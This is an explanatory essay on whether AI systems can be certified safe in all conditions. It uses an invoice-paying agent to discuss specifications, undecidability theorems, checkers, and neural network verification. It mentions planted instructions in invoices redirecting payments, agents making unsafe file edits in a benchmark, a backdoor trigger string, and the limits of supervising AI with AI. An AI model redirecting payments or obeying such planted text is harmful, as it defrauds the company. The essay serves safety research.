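# Strong Alignment as a Verification Standard: Can an AI System Be Certified Safe in All Deployment Conditions?

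## What a certificate of strong alignment would have to state

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people intend. A system is strongly aligned if it meets its safety requirement in every condition it could encounter in deployment, including conditions nobody tested. Companies and regulators could use a certificate of strong alignment, but much of the difficulty of certifying an AI system becomes clear when one tries to write the statement the certifier would sign.

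Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human oversight, usually by calling software tools. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier and instructs the bank. It must never pay an account that is not on the company's list of authorised accounts. The risk of such a payment is realistic. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a test of whether an instruction planted in an invoice can make a bill-paying assistant send the money to someone other than the vendor.

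### Meeting a specification and choosing the right one

Researchers define "alignment" in many ways, some of them incompatible, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend, though whose intentions should count is also disputed. Scientists cannot yet say what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most of the research is about behaviour. A definition limited to behaviour suits certification because a certifier can gather evidence about behaviour. It is also close to one of the main framings that *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds in the literature, in which alignment means keeping to safety constraints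 even when users try to get around them.

A specification turns the intention into a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "No payment to an account off the list" is what computer scientists call a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives an example of each. The safety property is that an agent that makes transactions never invests before another agent has calculated the risk, and the liveness property is that every user request eventually gets a response. An invoice agent that pays nobody satisfies its safety property, so a company that wants its bills paid needs a liveness property too. A certificate that the agent meets one of these properties is not evidence that it meets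 the other.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification was the right one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, phrase the two questions as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a thing fulfils its specified requirements, and validation as the same confirmation for the requirements of a specific intended use.

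The invoice agent could pass verification and still lose the company a lot of money. It could pay the same bill twice, or pay ten thousand euros for a thousand-euro order, while sending money only to authorised accounts. Russell and colleagues cite an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement is wrong, and a proof that the robot meets it would not reveal the error. No one can prove the requirement itself correct either, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

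ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines attestation as issuing a statement that somebody has shown that specified requirements are met. Attestation by the supplier is called a declaration, and attestation by an independent third party is called certification. The statement covers a range of objects, called its scope, and is not by itself a legal guarantee. Computer scientists use "certificate" more loosely, for any proof that others can check, whoever supplies it. Both uses fit a working definition: a certificate states that a named system has a named property under named assumptions, and it comes with evidence that others can check.

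### Four claims about the invoice agent

Let x be a complete situation the agent could face in one use, including the invoice, the supplier's record, messages from staff, the contents of the agent's memory, and whatever its tools return. Language models generate text partly at random, so x must also include the random draws. Otherwise the same x could lead to different outcomes. Let V(x) = 1 if the agent pays an unauthorised account in situation x, and V(x) = 0 if it does not. The symbol ∀ means "for every". A certifier could sign any of four statements.

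1. A test record: the agent passed these tests. In symbols, ∀x ∈ T: V(x) = 0, where T is a finite list of situations that somebody actually ran.
2. A failure-rate bound: the agent's failure probability is at most p. In symbols, P(V(x) = 1) ≤ p for x drawn from a stated distribution D, with confidence 1 − α.
3. A limited guarantee: the agent never violates the specification on a stated set of inputs. In symbols, ∀x ∈ B: V(x) = 0, where the certificate describes the set B.
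4. Strong alignment: the agent never violates the specification under any condition. In symbols, ∀x ∈ X: V(x) = 0, where X contains every situation that deployment could produce.

A test record covers only past behaviour. If the test set T contains 500 invoices, the claim applies only to those 500. It would also be true of an agent that had memorised them and then wired the next payment to a stranger.

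The failure-rate bound uses probability to extend the test results to untested cases. The certifier wants D to match the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which different situations arise in real use. The confidence 1 − α describes the method, not the agent. With α = 0.05, a tester who repeated the whole exercise many times on fresh samples would state a correct bound at least 95% of the time. Even a very small p allows failures. With p at one in a million and 2,000 invoices a day, the bound permits an average of 0.73 misdirected payments a year, and a thousand companies with the same agent could expect up to 730 between them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives this accumulation as one reason near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. A worse problem is that a thief will look for an x with V(x) = 1 and send it, rather than sample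 from D.

Under a limited guarantee, the agent never fails inside B, rather than rarely, so the guarantee also protects against the thief as long as the thief stays inside B. For example, B could be every invoice in one fixed electronic format, for at most €10,000, from any of 400 suppliers on file, when the agent has exactly two tools. Nobody can test all of B, because the free-text note alone, at 200 characters from an alphabet of 100, can take 10^400 values. The certifier therefore has to argue from how the agent works. But the guarantee no longer depends on a good guess at D, because an agent that never fails on B has a failure probability of zero under any distribution that stays inside B.

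Strong alignment is formally the same claim over a larger set. The practical difference is that the certifier chooses B and can write it down, whereas X is whatever the world turns out to contain. According to Russell and colleagues, a verification theorem for an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A limited guarantee has that form, but strong alignment requires the behaviour to satisfy ψ without any assumptions about the environment.

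The claims are listed in order of ambition, but a more ambitious claim doesn't always imply the less ambitious ones. An agent that failed one test in ten thousand can still satisfy a failure-rate bound. A limited guarantee implies a failure-rate bound only to the extent that real invoices fall inside B. If 1% fall outside, the agent's failure rate could be as high as 1%. Strong alignment does imply all the other claims, provided that the tests and the distribution contain only situations that could really occur.

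*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make the system do, including under conditions absent from the evaluation. Read literally, this requires strong alignment, but the paper's models of good practice are aircraft and medical devices, where certifiers ask for evidence that specific failures will not occur at unacceptable rates across the operating conditions. This standard bounds the failure rate under carefully stated conditions, and mature industries have mostly accepted such bounds instead of a guarantee that failures will never occur.

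### Other meanings of "strong alignment"

"Strong alignment" has no settled meaning. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, call a system strongly aligned if it understands what human values are, can reason about agents' intentions, and can represent the causal effects of actions. They argue that a system needs all of this to notice a threat to human values that nobody has pointed out. Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot from 2023 and early 2024 did well on their questions that named dignity outright but mostly failed on scenarios that left the values implicit. A weakly aligned system behaves well without this understanding, as when it respects privacy by protecting a fixed list of data categories. They expressly set aside whether a system behaves correctly in pursuit of the objectives people intended, which is the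 question a certifier of the invoice agent would ask.

A system can be strongly aligned in either sense without being strongly aligned in the other. An invoice agent that compares every account with the list, and has no way to do anything else, would not break its rule in any condition, yet Khamassi and colleagues would call it weakly aligned at best, since it does not understand what theft is. A system with all the understanding they require could still break the rule. They say that their three conditions can lead to misalignment when combined with different priorities among values or with an intention to misalign.

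"Strong" has another meaning in "weak-to-strong alignment", where it describes the more capable model. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies how to train more capable models on supervision from less capable ones. Strong alignment is also easy to confuse with several related ideals, including some that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets aside in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* "Complete alignment" requires superintelligent AI that fully shares the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection. "Safety at all scales" requires the ability to go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could build, and "permanent safety" requires a world secure forever against losing control to AI. Strong alignment concerns one system and one specification. The invoice agent could have it without sharing anyone's values, and it would not guarantee that next year's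 version of the agent won't empty the account.

### The model and the system around it

So far "the agent" has referred both to the model, the learned component that turns text into more text or into requests for action, and to the deployed system, with its tools, memory and users. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, write the system as S = (M, H, E). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that determines which tools it can call, what it sees and remembers, and which of its requests go through. E is the environment, the files, databases or websites that actions affect. At each turn the harness shows the model some of the environment, the model requests an action, and the harness executes or blocks it. The next turn starts from the resulting state.

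Bisconti and colleagues also measured how much the harness matters. Their benchmark gives an agent a series of harmless edits to make in a simulated office workspace, then adds a request that would leave a file in an unsafe state. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 23.1% of cases under the benchmark's own harness and in 3.8% under another. But under the second harness the agent also stopped doing most of its legitimate work, and a score that rewards both useful action and restraint fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a change of harness raised the failure rate slightly, from 20.5% to 24.4%. A model's failure rate therefore means little unless the harness is named.

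For the invoice agent, the difference determines what there is to certify. *APort Vault* (2026) points out that a bad transfer can be stopped either by the model, which can decline to request it, or by a check between the model and the payment tool, which can block it. Suppose the company installs such a check to compare every account number with the list. Even if the model is easily fooled, the system will not pay strangers, provided that the check works, nobody has tampered with the list, and the agent has no other route to the money. These conditions all concern the harness and the environment, and studying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not show whether any of them holds.

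Sound components do not guarantee a safe system either. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson holds that safety emerges from the whole system and is not a property of any single component. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies this point to AI, and Großmann argues that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to groups of them. If a second agent maintains the list and adds suppliers on request, the two agents together can pay a thief who asks to be added, even though each does exactly what its specification requires.

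A claim of strong alignment must specify which system it covers and which disturbances count as conditions that system faces, rather than changes that turn it into a different system. If the conditions included a burglar replacing the agent's software, no agent would pass.

### What a checking procedure can get right

A checking procedure takes a system and either certifies it or does not. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) assesses such procedures by three criteria. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the required property. It is complete if it certifies every system that has the property. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system, so doubling the size might multiply the running time by four or eight but would not square it.

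Soundness, completeness and tractability are each easy to achieve if one gives up enough of the others. A procedure that refuses every system is sound and fast, and one that certifies every system is complete and fast. Checking a payment rule by trying every combination of its inputs is sound and complete but not tractable. If the rule reads 10 yes/no fields, such as whether the supplier is on file and whether the amount matches the order, there are 1,024 cases to check. With 60 fields there are more than 10^18, which would take about 36,500 years at a million cases a second.

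A certificate cannot do without soundness, because an unsound procedure can certify a dangerous system. Incompleteness is more of a commercial problem, because an incomplete procedure fails to certify some good systems. A refusal therefore does not show that anything is wrong with a system.

What a checker can achieve also depends on its access to the system. Black-box checking uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box checking may also use the code or the weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add grey-box access, which covers part of the system's internals, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. With white-box access, an auditor can use the network's internal calculations to guide a search for inputs that make it fail, study the mechanisms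 behind a behaviour, or train the model a little further to see whether dormant abilities appear.

Suppose a dishonest contractor has added a line to the invoice agent's code that pays a certain account whenever the invoice note contains a particular 20-character string. A black-box checker would have to test an input containing that string to discover the trick, while a white-box checker can find the line by reading the code. If the same trick is in a neural network's weights, there is no line to find, so white-box access still helps, but less than it might seem.

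Agarwal describes a toy system simple enough to check by hand. It has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and it outputs 1 for every input greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs between 0 and 1, which means θ ≤ 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a black-box checker whose queries all miss that interval cannot distinguish them. A query at 0.05 would, but the checker would have to know to try it. A white-box checker can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is a sound, complete and instant check. The example therefore shows a difficulty only for black-box checkers, although Agarwal presents it as an illustration of limits on checking in general. Real networks are hard for white-box checkers too, but for other reasons.

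### Open-ended tasks

A task is open-ended when nobody can specify its inputs, tools and consequences in advance. Having many possible inputs does not by itself make a task open-ended. There are 10^400 possible invoice notes, far too many to test, but "any string of 200 characters" describes them all, and a proof can start from that description.

Suppose the company then gives the agent a larger role, letting it read email, browse suppliers' websites, write and run its own scripts, sign up for new services and negotiate payment terms. Its inputs could now include anything that anyone on the internet writes, and its set of tools would grow as it works. Its actions would affect other people, whose reactions would become new inputs. Some consequences may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction,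 which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous.

This is a problem for strong alignment regardless of computing power. The formula ∀x ∈ X: V(x) = 0 presupposes that X is a definite set and that V has a definite value for each of its members. A certifier can more or less supply both for the narrow invoice agent, but neither for the promoted agent with a specification like "never harm the company". One way out is to keep a specification that stays checkable in all conditions. "No payment to an account off the list" still qualifies, as long as all the money passes through the check, but it captures very little of what people mean when they ask whether such an agent is safe. The other way out is to replace X with a declared set B. Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified objectives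 are achievable under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended ones.

Could a certifier with full access to a capable AI system, and as much computing time as anyone could realistically provide, ever have good grounds to certify it as strongly aligned for open-ended work? If not, how much can the evidence show beyond a test record, and what should the people who deploy the system do about what it can't show?

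## Why no general procedure can decide whether every program is safe

The broadest argument against certifying strong alignment comes from the theory of computation. Even if a certifier has all of the system's code, an exact description of the forbidden action, and unlimited time, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever perform that action. Mathematicians have known results of this kind since the 1930s, and nobody disputes them. People do disagree about how much they matter for AI, since a company that wants to certify its invoice agent does not need a procedure that works on every program.

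### From halting to harm

Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. Suppose the programs are numbered and some program D computes D(e, w) = 1 if program number e halts on input w, and 0 if it doesn't. We can then write a program G that takes a number n, computes D(n, n), and loops forever if the result is 1 and halts if it is 0. G is a program, so it has a number, g. If D(g, g) = 1, then G loops on input g, and if D(g, g) = 0, then G halts on input g. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

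A perfect safety checker could decide whether any machine M halts on any input w, which Turing proved no general procedure can do. For each M and w, we can write a program p that simulates M on w and performs a forbidden action if the simulation halts. For the invoice agent, that action might be paying one euro to an account that isn't on the list. The simulation runs in isolation, so nothing M does inside it counts as a real action, and p has no other way to break the rule. Therefore p is safe exactly when M never halts on w, and checking p for safety would settle whether M halts. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this construction to Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who in 2021 applied it to whether an AI system would harm people and whether anyone could contain a superintelligent one.

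Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from one forbidden action to almost any requirement on behaviour. A program's behaviour here means the function it computes, which includes both what it outputs and the inputs for which it never outputs anything. Call a set of behaviours non-trivial if some programs have a behaviour in the set and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial set, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is in the set.

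The proof uses the same construction. Suppose the program that never outputs anything is outside P, and pick a program q whose behaviour is in P. Given M and w, write a program that takes an input y, simulates M on w, and outputs q(y) if the simulation halts. If M halts on w, the new program behaves exactly like q, so it is in P. If M never halts on w, the new program never outputs anything, so it is outside P. A procedure that decided membership in P would therefore decide whether M halts on w. If the program that never outputs anything is in P, the same argument works with a q outside P.

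Rice's theorem covers only what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, are decidable. Many practical checkers depend on this exception.

### What finite evidence can settle

A perfect checker is impossible, and Pérez-Acle shows that a weaker goal is too. There is no way to ensure that every safe program has some finite piece of evidence that a machine can verify, even if finding it may take luck or a very long time. In his setting, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each may run. He considers three rules: the program must never perform a forbidden action, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every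 request.

If a program takes the forbidden action at step 4,312, that step number is enough evidence, because anyone can run the program that far and check. But if it runs for a thousand steps without taking the action, it may still do so at step 1,001. A mathematical proof can establish safety for many programs, but not for every safe program. Suppose every safe program had checkable evidence of its safety, and let p be a program that simulates M on input w and takes the forbidden action only if M halts. We could then decide whether M halts on w by running M while searching through all possible evidence that p is safe. Either M would halt or we would find the evidence, so this procedure would always give the right answer, but Turing proved that no procedure can do so for every M and w.

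For confidentiality, no system of evidence can cover all the compliant programs or all the leaky ones. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and we compare the program's output when the bit is 0 with its output when the bit is 1. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later. If the two runs publish different figures in the same place, the program is plainly leaking. But if one run has published a figure and the other has published nothing, there may be a leak, or the second run may be slow and about to publish the same figure. Some leaks consist only of one run never publishing a figure that the other publishes.

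Finite observation also can neither prove nor disprove that a system eventually answers every customer. Answering one customer today is no evidence that tomorrow's will be answered, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer. The invoice agent's liveness property, that it eventually pays every valid bill, has this form. If there is a deadline, such as payment within 30 days, one late payment proves a violation, but no finite number of on-time payments proves that all future bills will be paid on time.

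Pérez-Acle also identifies which requirements on visible behaviour allow evidence for every program that meets them. Roughly, a finite record of events must be enough to establish compliance, and nothing the program does afterwards may undo it. For example, a requirement to publish a signed attestation before acting qualifies. He advises people who write rules for AI agents to use this form where they can. The advice is sound but of limited use, because the requirements people care about most, such as never paying a thief, concern what must never happen.

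### Safe programs that a checker misses

Some programs that escape certification are short and easy to read. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one that is not such a sum. This program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every test. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001. Nobody can certify the Goldbach program without proving the conjecture, which Pérez-Acle treats as open. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026), a preprint from November, announces a proof, but no confirmation was known as of early December 2026.

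The set of programs people can certify changes over time. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds a counterexample, so it yields a program of the same kind. Nobody could have certified that program until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Better mathematicians, human or artificial, can keep adding to the programs we can certify, but no fixed method of checking will ever cover all the safe ones.

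Anyone who has a sound checker can write a safe program, q, that the checker fails to certify. The program q goes through all possible pieces of evidence, one after another, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that the checker accepts as showing that q is safe. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own code in this way. If the checker accepted any evidence for q, then q would find it and perform the forbidden action, so the checker would have certified an unsafe program, which a sound checker never does. The search therefore never succeeds, and q is safe but uncertified.

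The missed program, q, is only a constant number of bits longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each time it took fewer than 950 extra characters. Anyone who believes that the checker is sound has just read a proof that q is safe, and could add that proof to the checker as a special case, but the enlarged checker would then miss another program.

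Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, go further with almost the same construction, concluding that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. Under their strict definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume to be safe, and an AGI has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their program runs the AI system on the program's own code, loops forever if the system classifies the program as always halting, and otherwise halts at once. A safe system must therefore abstain, while a human who assumes the system is safe can prove in a few lines that the program halts.

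This is correct, but it shows less than the title suggests. The system fails on one contrived problem. Its next version could solve that problem but would fail on a new program written about that version. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result is a worst case and that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also define "safe" in terms of what a system asserts, so an invoice agent could be wrong about many halting problems and still send every payment to the right account.

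### Deadlines, and how often the hard cases arise

Real systems put time limits on the programs they run. If a program may run for at most T steps, its safety is decidable, because a checker can run it in isolation for T steps and see whether it performs a forbidden action. A checker that reads the code can finish sooner on most programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do so on every program and always be right. He constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within T steps, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take time on the order of T on this program, even though the program's code is only about as long as the number T written in digits.

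He tried this against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction, were each wrong about their own adversary at every limit. A faster checker must leave some programs undecided or make mistakes. So in the worst case, a perfect check in advance is no faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action when it comes up.

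To find out how common this problem is, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. He applied a crude test that passes any program that does nothing forbidden in its first H steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the test missed 30.2% with H = 8, 2.9% with H = 16, and 0.2% with H = 32. With H = 64 it missed two programs in the whole collection, and with H = 128 or more it missed none. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

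The same test did worse on confidentiality. However long it ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. At the two longest horizons he examined, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds.

These percentages are weak evidence about the code an AI agent would write. Nobody writes programs by choosing instructions at random, and business software often waits on purpose, as when a script pays suppliers on the last day of the month. Even a program with no self-reference can beat the crude test for any fixed H by counting down from a large enough number before it acts. The contrast between random and hostile programs is still useful because it shows why the certifier should ask where the programs come from. If a thief can influence the invoice agent's scripts, for example through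 the text of an invoice, random programs are the wrong comparison.

### Proving one program safe

The main reply to these theorems is that they concern a single procedure that has to handle every program. They do not rule out proving that one particular program is safe. For one program, deciding is trivial in the technical sense, because either the procedure that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. Someone still has to find out which one is right, but mathematicians and engineers do that sort of work all the time. The certifier can also reject a program that is too hard to verify and ask for an easier one, an option the theorems leave out.

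In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable. They propose that, instead of starting from arbitrary models, developers start with a finite set of components that provably have the required property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This method produces an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

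One of their constructions works for any model that always halts. A judge function J(i, o) takes the input i and the model's proposed output o, and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless default that the judge accepts. The combined system then satisfies J on every input, regardless of the model's internals. The invoice agent's payment check is such a filter.

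The guarantee is only as good as J, and Melo and colleagues call defining J the main practical difficulty. The filter also judges one output at a time, so it could approve the same bill twice. A single answer from a language model always ends because developers cap its length, but Melo and colleagues warn that an agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may never stop. They would limit that loop too, so that the whole agent reaches a final state within a set number of steps. They point out that halting makes the system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. A rule about single actions, such as the account rule, can be enforced even if the agent never halts, as long as the check itself always finishes and every payment has to pass through it.

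Pérez-Acle gives the general form of this reply. Let P be the set of all safe programs, and let O be the smaller set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit because someone needs them to run. The gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise P exactly. It needs some set A that includes all of O and nothing outside P, which he calls a separator:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict, admits every program it must and admits no unsafe program exists exactly when some decidable set A contains all the required programs and only safe ones. Suppose the scripts the invoice agent has to run all follow one template, in which the only route to the bank is a function that checks the list. A could then be the set of scripts that match the template. A checker can quickly decide whether a script matches by examining its text, and every matching script is safe provided that the function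 is correct.

Engineers already use separators. The eBPF verifier protects an operating system's kernel by admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. This leaves the harder work of writing the proof to the supplier, which looks more attractive now that AI models can write machine-checkable proofs millions of lines long.

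Both methods reject some safe programs, and how many depends on the programs and on the list. Sound methods decided safety for 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in Pérez-Acle's small test language. A much cruder list, which admits only systems with no forbidden action anywhere in their description, accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states but 47.3% of those with five.

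If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, A has to equal P, so no separator exists. How much the undecidability results matter for a deployment therefore depends on how much the company insists on running. The narrow invoice agent needs a few kinds of script, so its O is small. The promoted agent writes whatever scripts the job seems to need, so nobody can write down its O in advance.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

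A proof about one program could stop applying if the program later changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita uses this point to try to rebut the reply above, arguing that no AI system can both be general and be certified to stay safe.

Gumbau Mezquita begins with fixed systems. Because real computers are finite and so seem to fall outside Rice's theorem, the argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, and it can describe a complete run of a finite machine. Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

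A certificate concerns one system, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety in one fixed finite structure can be decided by exhaustive search, though the search may be too long to carry out. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but particular sentences can still be proved for all finite structures, sometimes easily. For example, it can follow from how the harness is written that no payment goes out unchecked, however much memory the machine has. Gumbau Mezquita demands more because a system that modifies itself might turn into any configuration, so the claim about generality depends on the analysis of self-modification.

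That analysis treats a step of self-modification as a rule Φ that takes a program x and returns its next version, Φ(x). As before, a program is safe if its behaviour is in the set P. The theorem states that, under certain conditions on Φ, no procedure can decide for every program x whether its status stays the same, meaning that x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified to persist only if its behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

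One of the theorem's conditions is that Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose a system spends up to an hour before each change looking for a proof that the new version is safe, and adopts the change only if it finds one. If the proof method is sound, a safe version never leads to an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply to this system. If the first version is safe, every later version is too, even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. For example, an invoice agent could go on learning new document formats and languages forever, with a fresh proof each time that payments still go only to listed accounts.

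In its discussion of practical measures, the paper acknowledges that restricting Φ to a fixed set of permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, though this limits its capacity for self-improvement somewhat. The relation between generality and certifiability is therefore a matter of degree. This would not hold if a truly general system had to be free to make any change, including unsafe ones, but under that definition it is unsurprising that nobody can guarantee the system will stay safe.

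The derivation also has a gap, which appears in the paper's own example. There P is the set of programs that answer every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that answers at most input 0, so the new version is never in P. Someone who knows that the current version is in P can therefore always correctly answer "no" when asked whether the next one will be. Yet the paper concludes that no algorithm can answer this question. The undecidable part of the example is whether the current version is in P, which the conclusion assumes is already known. A weaker claim does hold, namely that for some rules Φ, no procedure can determine for every safe program whether the next version will be safe. This is a good reason not to let a system use such a rule, and the system that waits for a proof doesn't use one.

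A system that waits for proofs will pass up improvements that are safe but that it can't prove safe within the hour. The system must also be unable to change the part that checks the proofs. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. To replace its proof checker with one that relies on an equally strong theory, the system would have to show that the new checker never approves anything unsafe, and in general it could not show this using only the theory it already has. People would have to approve the replacement on other grounds or keep the old checker.

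Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system can't do the supervising, because a weaker supervisor would miss violations and one strong enough to catch them would itself be an AGI that needs a supervisor. The claim about weaker supervisors relies on a definition under which the supervisor's verdict depends only on the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. This definition fits black-box checkers but not white-box checkers, which can be far simpler than the systems they check.

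### What finite memory changes for language models

Pérez-Acle's theorems about unlimited running time apply when programs can express any computation and have no time limit. A language model on its own doesn't meet these conditions. It reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations to produce the next one. If the length of its answer is capped, it always halts. Melo and colleagues note that one could in principle check all 2^L inputs of L bits, so whether the model ever gives a forbidden output is decidable.

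Safety is decidable for a program with finite memory, but the procedure is of no direct practical use. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 different full contexts. Pérez-Acle makes the point more generally. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has done nothing forbidden after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never do anything forbidden. But with 1,000 bytes of memory, 2^m is already about 10^2,408. Even a cleverer checker, if it is right about every program with m bits of memory, needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and its own memory can't be much smaller than m bits.

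Those lower bounds apply to a checker that must handle every program of a given size, so a quick proof may still be possible for a single network with a helpful structure. Trained networks may not have such a structure.

The agent built around the model can differ from the model itself. Once the harness lets it write files, query databases and run its own scripts, its working memory includes the storage it can reach, and its scripts are in languages that can express any computation. A gatekeeper for those scripts faces the problem that Pérez-Acle describes, with a time limit T if the harness enforces one. The randomness in a language model's output doesn't change this, because each script is an ordinary program by the time it reaches the gatekeeper. Randomness in the gatekeeper doesn't help either. If a randomized gatekeeper were right with probability at least two thirds on every program,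 one could add up the probabilities of its possible runs until one verdict's total passed one half, and that procedure would be a perfect deterministic gatekeeper.

A company can therefore choose, through the design of the harness, which problem the certifier faces. If the invoice agent's harness offers two fixed tools and no way to run code, the undecidability results do not apply, and the difficulty is the number of contexts in which the model might act. To avoid checking them one at a time, the certifier would need a proof, derived from the trained network's weights, that covers huge numbers of inputs at once.

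## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs. A verifier takes a trained network, including all its weights, a set of inputs, and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. It gives one of three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the set breaks the condition. A counterexample is an input that does break it, which anyone can confirm by running the network. "Unknown" usually means that the verifier ran out of time.

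A proof gives the certifier a guarantee only for inputs in the declared set B. Since a deployed network is finite, the open question is how much computation a proof requires.

### A proof by hand

A very small network shows where the cost comes from. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds the two results:

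y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the certifier wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, calculates the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method allows both units to reach 1 at once. In fact, the first unit reaches 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the second only when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

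Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The claim holds in both cases, so the verifier can return "proved".

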